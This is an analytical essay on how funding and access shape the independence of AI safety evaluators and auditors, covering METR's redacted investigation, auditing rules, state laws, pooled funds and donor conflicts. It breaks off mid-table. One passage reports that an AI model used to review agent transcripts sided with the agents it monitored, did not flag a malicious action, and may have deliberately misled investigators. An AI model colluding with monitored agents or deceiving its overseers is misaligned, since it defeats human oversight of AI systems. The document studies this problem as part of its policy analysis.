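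OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information before publication. The two sides tried to agree on wording wherever OpenAI removed something, and METR could state at the top of the report whether important information was missing without an explanation. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100.

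OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets and factual errors, and METR edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of its draft in response. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with developers and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

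This is better evidence of access dependence than any calculation, because an evaluator that received no fee is describing the effect on its own report. It doesn't show that the effect was large. Some of the edits may have made the report more accurate, and METR had a good reason to want companies to keep inviting investigators. But drift is most likely in emphasis and tone, and a reader can't tell how the first draft differed. A published log of OpenAI's requests would have helped.

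METR acknowledges that its staff could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR says it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Paying for the model instead of using it for free would not have removed this scientific drawback. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let its transcripts leave the company.

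A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism is fair about the right to redact and the narrow scope, but it gives OpenAI too little credit for what it volunteered, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Both the restrictions and the voluntary disclosures support the commenter's other suggestion, that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents, because another developer could have refused everything OpenAI agreed to.

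### Rules proposed for AI auditors

Detailed proposals for such independence already existed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a profession of AI auditors who would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Their rules on money and staff start with the ban on pay that depends on results. They consider this ban insufficient because, as in the calculation above, an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report.

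They would therefore add several other rules:

- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit. Everyone else on the team should disclose any they own.
- An audit organisation should not depend on one client for a material share of its revenue.
- It should keep auditing strictly apart from other services, such as consulting.
- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
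- Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor who demands less access or publishes less.

The revenue limit will be hard to apply. Other professions often cap each client's share of annual fees at 10% or 15%. An auditor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There are only a few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also take on clients outside frontier AI, but it would then have less time to specialise.

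Limiting the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one developer might reduce its incentive to soften its findings. Suppose an auditor with $10 million in annual revenue hopes for $3 million of work next year from one developer. A 15% limit would cut this to $1.5 million, which in the earlier example was just low enough to make softening a losing choice. If the auditor expected $1.5 million a year for several years, the total would still be large enough to tempt it.

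Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions because experts are scarce. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised groups that evaluate frontier AI for safety, and many experts in the field own shares in a developer. For example, someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. That is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor makes the decisions. They say that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings has improved results in financial auditing. The same requirement here would make it riskier for lead auditors to put their names to somebody else's work.

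They also accept that a developer should be able to correct factual errors and comment on preliminary conclusions. The auditor should document those comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Under this arrangement, at least whoever oversees the auditor could have inspected OpenAI's comments on METR's tone.

Many of the paper's authors have an interest in the proposal. Several work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators that could gain clients, donors or influence if auditing became standard. Some of the proposed rules would cost those organisations money, which makes the proposal look less self-serving. Not every author endorses every part of the proposal.

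#### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, RAND, Transluce and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, is a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure, instead of confirming what the company has already measured.

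A shared standard is most useful during negotiations. A single evaluator that insists on choosing its methods may lose the job to one that doesn't, but a developer has less to gain from switching if every credible evaluator asks for the same thing. The standard works only while evaluators keep to it, and the forum can recommend terms but cannot legally impose them. Contracts have varied widely, and developers have sometimes not even named the evaluators they used.

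### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Financial auditors face the same incentive and have had much longer to address it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both its audit and consulting fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for firms that audit US public companies.

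| Issue | US public companies since 2002 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Side services | Auditors may not provide bookkeeping, valuations, legal services and several other services to companies they audit | Strict separation of auditing from consulting |
| Long relationships | The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, but the firm may stay | A large pool of auditors instead of a few that return repeatedly |
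| Moves between auditor and client | One-year wait before a firm can audit a company whose top finance executives recently worked on its audit | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | Standard contracts, and research into other ways to pay |
| Outside oversight | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines firms | A similar non-profit body, with standards that the government approves |

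The ban on side services reduces *V*, because a client can no longer reward a friendly audit with a large consulting contract. Inspections raise *c*, because inspectors can open the auditor's files and see whether the evidence supported its opinion, even if the audited company never fails. Inspections would probably be the most valuable reform to copy in AI, because an inspector with access to an evaluator's drafts and test results wouldn't need to repeat the test on the original model.

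Rotating the lead partner has a limited effect. A new partner has no long friendship with the client and may notice what a predecessor overlooked, but the firm still wants to keep the contract. Requiring the firm itself to rotate would remove its hope of renewal near the end of its term. However, there are so few qualified AI evaluators that a developer might soon run out of them, and each new one would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. For now, rotating the lead assessor while keeping the organisation seems more practical.

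None of these reforms stopped companies from paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing still became a "rubber stamp" in the years before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay AI auditors instead, but don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic said there was still no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded assessors because the work was urgent.

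### State laws on AI auditors

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 and became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

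Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated expertise, including in frontier AI safety. The law also has detailed requirements for screening auditors for conflicts of interest and publishing audit reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

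The requirement helps with one part of the client-pays problem, because a developer that dislikes an audit can't go without one the next year. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it can replace a critical one with a more accommodating one. Because the law requires an audit every year, a large client is also a steady source of income, which gives the auditor more reason to keep it. Conflict screening will catch an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it can't screen out the hope of being hired again, since every auditor the developer hires has it.

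Publication should help more, because former employees, rivals and other evaluators can compare the report with what they know. The fines are a weaker deterrent, because the state's attorney general can seek only up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers. An audit of compliance is also narrower than an assessment of whether a model is safe, since a developer could satisfy every duty in the Act and still release a model that an independent expert would have advised against releasing.

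The bill's definitions may make it easier for evaluators to get access to models. In a version published by the Illinois General Assembly, giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore give an evaluator an unreleased model without triggering the duties that apply on deployment. Developers could no longer cite those duties as a reason to refuse access, but they could still refuse.

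California has focused on who may act as an auditor. Senate Bill 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It sets out how "independent verification organisations" can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reports, while Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described a verification organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. The organisation's audits could check compliance with state law or measure a system against an "advanced safety standard".

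State designation could raise *L* considerably. An auditor may lose one client if a developer catches it in a mistake, but losing its designation could end all its business of that kind in California at once. The threat is credible only if the state inspects auditors' work and is willing to revoke a designation. If the state only checks qualifications when auditors apply, they could compete for clients by being lenient and still have an official title to reassure the public.

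Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two California bills, although OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement. Developers have commercial reasons to want recognised auditors, as they do to want a competent federal tester, but their support would be an odd reason to fault a law that makes outside scrutiny easier.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would also use licensed verification organisations. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that proposed this system and helped draft the bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence only partly addresses this, since a licensed evaluator can depend just as much on a large client.

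On 30 November 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. An agency would not need the developer's fees, but politicians could interfere with its reports, as the White House did when it told the American centre to stop publishing. A licensed private tester would be less exposed to political interference, but could still compete for the developer's next contract.

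Compulsory testing would reduce access dependence in either case, because a developer couldn't refuse to be tested. A developer that chose its private tester from a list of licensed organisations could still avoid the strictest ones. If a regulator assigned the tester instead, the developer couldn't punish criticism by hiring someone else, and it would matter much less whether the money for the test came from the company.

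## Pooled funds, intermediaries and donors with company stakes

Developers can pay for research without choosing who does it, and they don't have to wait for a regulator to assign testers. In a pooled fund, several payers put in money and someone else decides who receives it. An intermediary, such as a charity or a public institute, usually runs the fund. The alcohol trial also had an intermediary, but it passed the companies' money to a study that the companies had already discussed with the researchers. How much a fund protects research therefore depends on who holds four separate powers.

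| Power | What a payer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Paying in | Threaten to stop contributing |
| Setting the topics | Steer money away from questions that could hurt its business |
| Choosing recipients | Favour researchers whose views already suit it |
| Renewing grants | Drop a researcher who published something unwelcome |

Payers always decide whether to pay in. The pool protects researchers only if the payers have no control over topics, recipients or renewals.

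Suppose four developers each put £2 million a year into a fund that gives 16 laboratories £500,000 each, and one laboratory embarrasses one of the developers. If the developer funded that laboratory directly, it could cut off the whole £500,000. In the pool, it can only withdraw its £2 million, which would cut each laboratory's funding by £125,000 on average, including laboratories whose work the developer likes. This makes retaliation poorly targeted and easy to notice. But whoever runs the fund still stands to lose £2 million, and may choose laboratories more cautiously the next year. Multi-year contributions that developers cannot cancel would ease that pressure.

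### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, has £27 million from governments, companies, investors and philanthropists. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole sum went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's share, about a fifth of the money, would cover about 12 grants.

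OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. This is plausible for the first round because applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI joined later, when expert reviewers had already assessed a large pool of proposals.

The fund's rules are less reassuring about funders in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that a panel assesses the final applications, but that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers when the institute wrote this, so they could have scored applications from the start. Most of the attention, however, has gone to OpenAI, which joined after the deadline. There appears to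 be no public record of whether Anthropic or Amazon Web Services scored any applications.

Funders may also have some control over grant conditions. The British government uses a standard agreement that applicants cannot negotiate, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says other funders may issue different terms. A grantee's freedom to publish could therefore depend on which funder's money she receives. In a complete pool, every grantee would sign the same contract and wouldn't need to know which funder her money came from.

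The UK AI Security Institute says the fund's topics come from its published research priorities and that a team of outside advisers will "guide the direction and research focus". One of the seven advisers is Zico Kolter, whom the fund's page describes only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out in 2025 that he was also on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, whose entry is marked "TBC", is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Kolter was an adviser before OpenAI contributed to the fund, so he did not get the position because of the company's money. But a director of a company that contributes to the fund can now influence its choice of topics, and the fund's page should mention his role at OpenAI.

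Advisers can have conflicts of interest that don't involve a company. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is also an adviser to the fund. Nothing suggests that he took part in the decision. Excluding every adviser's organisation would rule out some strong applicants, but the fund would address the doubt by publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions.

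The institute does have one good separation among its own staff and experts, between those who help shape proposals and those who judge them. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned expert, but the final panel was independent of those experts.

The institute mostly decides whether funding is renewed. It pays grantees monthly in arrears if they meet agreed milestones. When it announced the 60 grants, it promised another round in the summer, but by August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. If those are small, some grantees will need new money just as they finish their projects, and the developers they met through the fund will be obvious people to ask.

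These weaknesses would matter more if the fund paid for product evaluations. Most of its projects are basic research in fields such as learning theory and economics, which seems unlikely to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The main risk is that the fund neglects topics that developers dislike. Barring companies from scoring applications would reduce that risk, and the fund would keep their expertise because company researchers could still give written technical advice.

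### How the AI Safety Fund lost its intermediary

The AI Safety Fund started with a stronger separation from its sponsors but later lost it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the McGovern and Packard foundations, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed more than $10 million. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, but they chose the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, to run the fund.

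Even then the companies had some influence. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said that Meridian's advisory committee would include both independent experts and experts from AI companies. In the first round Meridian invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition. The fund also supported only research on already deployed models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule may have been practical, since outsiders rarely have access to other models, but it meant that the fund could not pay for a study of whether a company should release its next model.

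In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that member companies fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through their representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six board members, who work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

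| Power | With Meridian in charge | With the Forum in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Paying in | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | The same donors' remaining money |
| Setting the topics | Meridian, advised by a committee that included company experts | The Forum, which plans narrow projects on urgent problems |
| Choosing recipients | Meridian: 12 grants, $4 million | The Forum: 11 grants, more than $5.2 million |
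| Renewing grants | Meridian | The Forum |

The companies that pay can now control all four powers through a board made up of their own employees. The philanthropic donors also still pay, but they have no seats on the board.

The change came in the middle of a funding round. Meridian had issued the calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content in late 2024, and the Forum awarded the grants in November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the grants were selected from more than 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process". It does not say who the reviewers were or whether board members saw the list before it was final.

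The grants are evidence against crude favouritism towards friendly academics. The recipients include SecureBio and Apollo Research, and an earlier grant paid for the virology test that SecureBio later used on GPT-5.5.

Apollo's grant shows why the intermediary mattered. Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The Forum doesn't build models, so read literally, the rule allows the grant. That reading is much harder to defend when a body that developers fund and oversee chooses the recipients than it was when an unconnected charity did. Apollo would do well to explain how its rule applies to pooled money.

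In at least one case, the Forum has kept its members from controlling the release of research results. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are funding a laboratory study of whether a leading AI model helps novices carry out a biological procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. The Forum could use a similar board to choose its grantees. The founders of the next fund could also name a successor to the intermediary in the fund's rules, so that the funders don't take over the money if the intermediary closes.

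### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a much older institution, has taken money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers founded it in 1980 to study how air pollution affects health. By 1986, 24 manufacturers of cars and engines were sharing the cost with the agency, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). EPA granted HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI's *HEI Sponsors* describes the two sides' funding as typically balanced.

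The agency's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the Health Effects Institute's board, which then appoints the scientific committees without consulting either of them. A research committee chooses studies by competition, and a separate review committee examines the results. The institute says it publishes all results, positive and negative, with the reviewers' commentary. The people who chose a study therefore can't suppress its results or approve them without outside review.

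Sponsors keep a little influence over topics because they may comment on a draft call for proposals. The institute's conflict policy bars them from applying for the money, reviewing applications or taking part in funding decisions (Health Effects Institute). This division is sensible because an engineer at a car company may know that a proposed study uses an obsolete engine, and the institute can hear this from her without letting her choose who does the work.

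The balance between the funders probably matters as much as the committees. Vehicle makers would rather not find that exhaust fumes are deadly, and a regulator that has set strict limits would rather not find that they are harmless, so a study slanted either way would upset a funder the institute needs. The AI Safety Fund's corporate funders compete with one another, but they would all lose from a finding that current training methods are unsafe.

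The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults, and an American Cancer Society study had followed more than 500,000. Both found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. When the EPA used these findings to justify tighter limits in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to publish medical records.

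Harvard and the society instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on the original studies. The team first checked samples of the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. It then tried many other statistical models to see whether smoking, income or another pollutant could explain the deaths.

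Krewski and his colleagues reported in 2000 that the original results held up. The Six Cities study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and their reanalysis found 28%. For the larger study, the figures were 17% and 18%. They also found complications, since sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths too, and the association with particles was stronger among people with less education. The dispute continued, and in 2018 the EPA proposed restricting its use of studies whose data were not public.

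The reanalysis could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because it used the same observational data. But it answered the accusation that the researchers had made errors or picked a convenient statistical model, without releasing anyone's medical records. AI developers hold similarly sensitive records of what people ask their models. An institute that both developers and their critics accepted in advance could examine such records and publish only its conclusions. It would still need the developer's consent, as HEI needed Harvard's, or a law requiring access.

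### The auditors of Gujarat

Neither the fund nor the institute has a comparison group, so nobody can say how its research would have looked under other arrangements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment that had one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as most AI developers do with evaluators.

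The economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest they changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that did not depend on the results.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
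- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

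Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from recruiting more honest auditors. This is strong evidence that evaluators' incentives affect what they report, and that changing those incentives can make their reports more truthful.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from pooled payment, because plants in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks all together. Pay for accuracy started later, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. Testing assignment, payment and checks separately and in every combination would have taken eight groups of about 59 plants each, probably too few to measure the differences well. The economists wanted to know whether a reformed system could work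 at all, and testing the changes as a package was a reasonable way to find out.

The parts probably reinforce one another. An auditor who gets a flat fee from a central fund has no reason to please the plant, but also has no reason to actually measure its emissions. Repeat checks supply that reason. With checks alone, the auditor would face pressure from inspectors to report accurately but would still have a client who wants a low reading.

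The checks used in this case would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer can remeasure particles in an afternoon with an agreed instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring a model's deception or its help with biological weapons, and a second team would need its own access to the model. Gujarat's auditors also seem to have invented numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to drift in emphasis and tone, which a repeat measurement would often miss.

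### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a system similar to Gujarat's. The leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on top companies' spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and note that large listed companies pay similar amounts for financial audits.

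An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, approve methods and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices and might benefit from such a fund.

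The proposal would weaken assessors' incentive to please the developers who pay them, because a developer could no longer choose its next assessor. Small groups would benefit most, because losing one client can halve their income. A fund could also pay for tests that no single company would commission, such as running the same deception test on every developer's models.

It has three weaknesses that the payers could exploit. Contributions would be voluntary, at least at first, and a company that resented the fund's choices could leave. If four companies spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion and $20 billion, they would contribute a total of $130 million, and the biggest would supply $50 million, or 38%. An administrator would find it hard to ignore a threat to withdraw that much of the budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat and stop companies from benefiting from the system's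 credibility without contributing.

Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to launch the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite Meridian's independent management as a precedent. But when they published this in July 2025, Meridian had already announced its closure and the Forum was taking over. Their example is now better evidence of how a fund can lose its independent administrator. The idea could still work, but the fund's founding documents would need to guarantee the administrator's independence in terms the companies couldn't change.

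The Gujarat experiment also suggests that the fund needs repeat checks. The proposal mentions the principle that two people should verify each piece of work, but it sets aside no money for a second team to redo a sample of assessments. A tenth of a $130 million annual budget would provide $13 million for this, enough for many repeated tests. Assessors would not know in advance which of their reports another team would check.

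Money from the fund would still not give assessors access to unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access and suggest technical ways to grant it safely, such as secure test environments. A company could pay its full contribution and then give a troublesome assessor a slow connection and an old version of the model. Members could agree to provide minimum access when they join, but only a law would bind companies that refuse to join.

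### Donors who own part of a developer

Pools and intermediaries are designed for money that comes openly from companies, but a growing amount of funding comes from people and foundations that own shares in those companies. Legally, these are private donations, and most pass through organisations that have no connection with the company's management. But the donor's wealth comes from the company, and often the donor's friends and beliefs do too.

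The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because it also controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it valued the foundation's stake at roughly $130 billion. A 1% change in OpenAI's value would change that stake by about $1.3 billion, 75 times the foundation's grant to SecureBio. The foundation decides what to fund, whom to fund and whether to renew, so it offers none of the protection of a pooled fund, even if its grantees build their own firewalls.

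Anthropic's money is more dispersed. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company and on its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. This outside estimate changes with the share price. Also in February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and many of them have promised to give part of their income to charity. Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets, and some may never be donated.

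Holden Karnofsky, who helps write Anthropic's safety policy and is married to the company's president, has said that employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible outside reviewers of the company. The February 2026 version of the policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A non-profit that owns no shares formally meets that requirement. But if half its budget came from Anthropic's employees, it would risk losing much of its funding by annoying them, and the company should say whether that counts as a financial interest.

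### Coefficient Giving

Much of the existing philanthropic money for AI safety comes through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* says that Karnofsky co-founded it and was its chief executive, later sharing the job. Fortune (2025) reported that he moved to Anthropic in January 2025, after his time at the Carnegie Endowment. The grantmaker's biggest funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round lists him among the investors.

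Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of internal rules, more detailed than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published about its grants. Staff who investigate grants must list financial interests and relationships that could matter, including those with partners, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to respond, and may tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the staff member stand aside altogether. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

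These rules would cover a grant officer whose husband works at Anthropic, but the summary doesn't mention the investments of the donors whose money the team distributes. The trading ban prevents people from profiting from inside information, but because it also bans selling, someone who already owns shares in a listed company would apparently keep them. The summary doesn't name any companies or say how many recusals there have been, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules have affected a grant to an AI evaluator.

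Coefficient has also started to resemble a pooled fund. It now has separate funds for areas such as AI safety, and it invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join them. An Anthropic engineer who gives this way does not choose the recipients, which protects an evaluator from her personal influence. The protection is much weaker if most of the other donors also own Anthropic shares, because they then share a financial interest, whereas HEI's funders wanted different answers.

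### Critics of these donors, and a reply

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous 2026 essay, argues that AI companies make their staff rich, and that the staff then fund the organisations meant to check those companies. As a result, it argues, groups whose work is compatible with the companies' plans find money more easily than groups that want the companies to stop, without anyone having to give an order. The essay reports no evidence that Karnofsky's position has influenced any of Coefficient's grants, but says no mechanism exists to prevent it. This last claim is too strong, because Coefficient has recusal rules, though the essay is right that outsiders can't see how they are applied.

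Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that, because grantmakers turn down most applicants and many people who worry about AI think protests and calls for a halt are a poor strategy. It would be more informative to compare how often Coefficient funds groups that want to restrict Anthropic with how often it funds equally qualified groups that don't.

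The opinions that donors share with the researchers they fund may have more influence than the donors' company stakes. Transformer notes that many staff at independent groups have the same view of the world as Anthropic's employees, and that billions of dollars would make that view even more prominent. A donor who sincerely believes that careful companies should build powerful AI first will tend to fund people who agree, even if she has sold all her shares. Recusal rules cannot fix this, but funders with other opinions could. Coefficient itself has said that it holds too large a share of the field's philanthropy and has asked others to correct its blind spots.

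Donors of this kind can answer that the work would not exist without them, because so little public money is available. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. People who have built these systems also know which questions to ask. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of the movement that many of these donors come from, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees spent their money on improving their own industry. Refusing all such donations would leave evaluators more dependent on developers' fees, which create a more direct conflict of interest.

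Some evidence suggests that such donors tolerate criticism. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Transformer printed both Elmore's accusation and a detailed account of Coefficient's links to Anthropic. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, although SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. SaferAI still ranked Anthropic above every other company, which could reflect favouritism or an accurate judgement of a weak field, and the ratings alone can't show which.

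The reply is more convincing for criticism in general than for the most damaging criticism. These donors have paid for research showing that models deceive people and that companies' safeguards fail, but such findings often support the case for more safety work at companies like Anthropic. It is less clear that the donors would keep funding a group whose findings implied that Anthropic should not exist. That group would have few other sources of funding.

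Recipients have responded differently. METR refuses gifts from developers' employees, while Epoch AI accepts money from the developers themselves. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees, even though FAR.AI also receives money from the AI Safety Fund.

A recipient that wants a policy should know which risk the policy is for. Suppose Anthropic's founders gave away the full $37.8 billion and one evaluator received a thousandth of it, $37.8 million, over many years. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the evaluator's expected income would fall by about $378,000. If the donors dropped the evaluator because of the report, it could lose the whole $37.8 million, a hundred times as much.

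Asking donors to sell their shares before they give would therefore remove only the smaller risk. An evaluator would gain more from gifts that arrive in full at the start, or from an intermediary that decides on renewals without consulting the donors. The evaluator could also cap the proportion of its income that comes from people with a stake in any one developer, including gifts made through a grantmaker. To apply the cap, it would need to know who the grantmaker's donors are and what they own, which grantmakers rarely publish.

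## Safety research carried out inside AI companies

An AI developer that dislikes a report by its own researchers can take away their jobs, data and draft, whereas a donor to outside researchers can only stop giving. Public bodies still need research done inside developers. The UN panel drew heavily on developers' evidence, and some experiments can be run only at the companies that hold the unreleased models.

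### What a host controls

A host's most obvious power is over employment. It sets a researcher's salary, decides whether to promote her and can dismiss her. It may also pay her partly in shares, which can give it power over her even after she leaves. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never used it to take anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

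The host company also allocates data and computing power. Its safety team competes with product teams for the same chips and may lose its share in any week, whereas a laboratory with a grant knows its budget for the year. A manager who turns down the safety team's request can truthfully say that a product team needed the chips more for a launch.

Before publication, the host's lawyers may check a paper for personal data, trade secrets and legal risk. These concerns are legitimate, but a finding that a product harms people could become evidence in court, so careful lawyers have a reason to object to the most important results. The host can also refuse permission to publish.

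These powers reach some researchers more than others.

| Researcher | Employment | Data and computing | Legal review | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher | The host can dismiss or reassign her | The host allocates both | Covers everything she writes about her work | The host decides |
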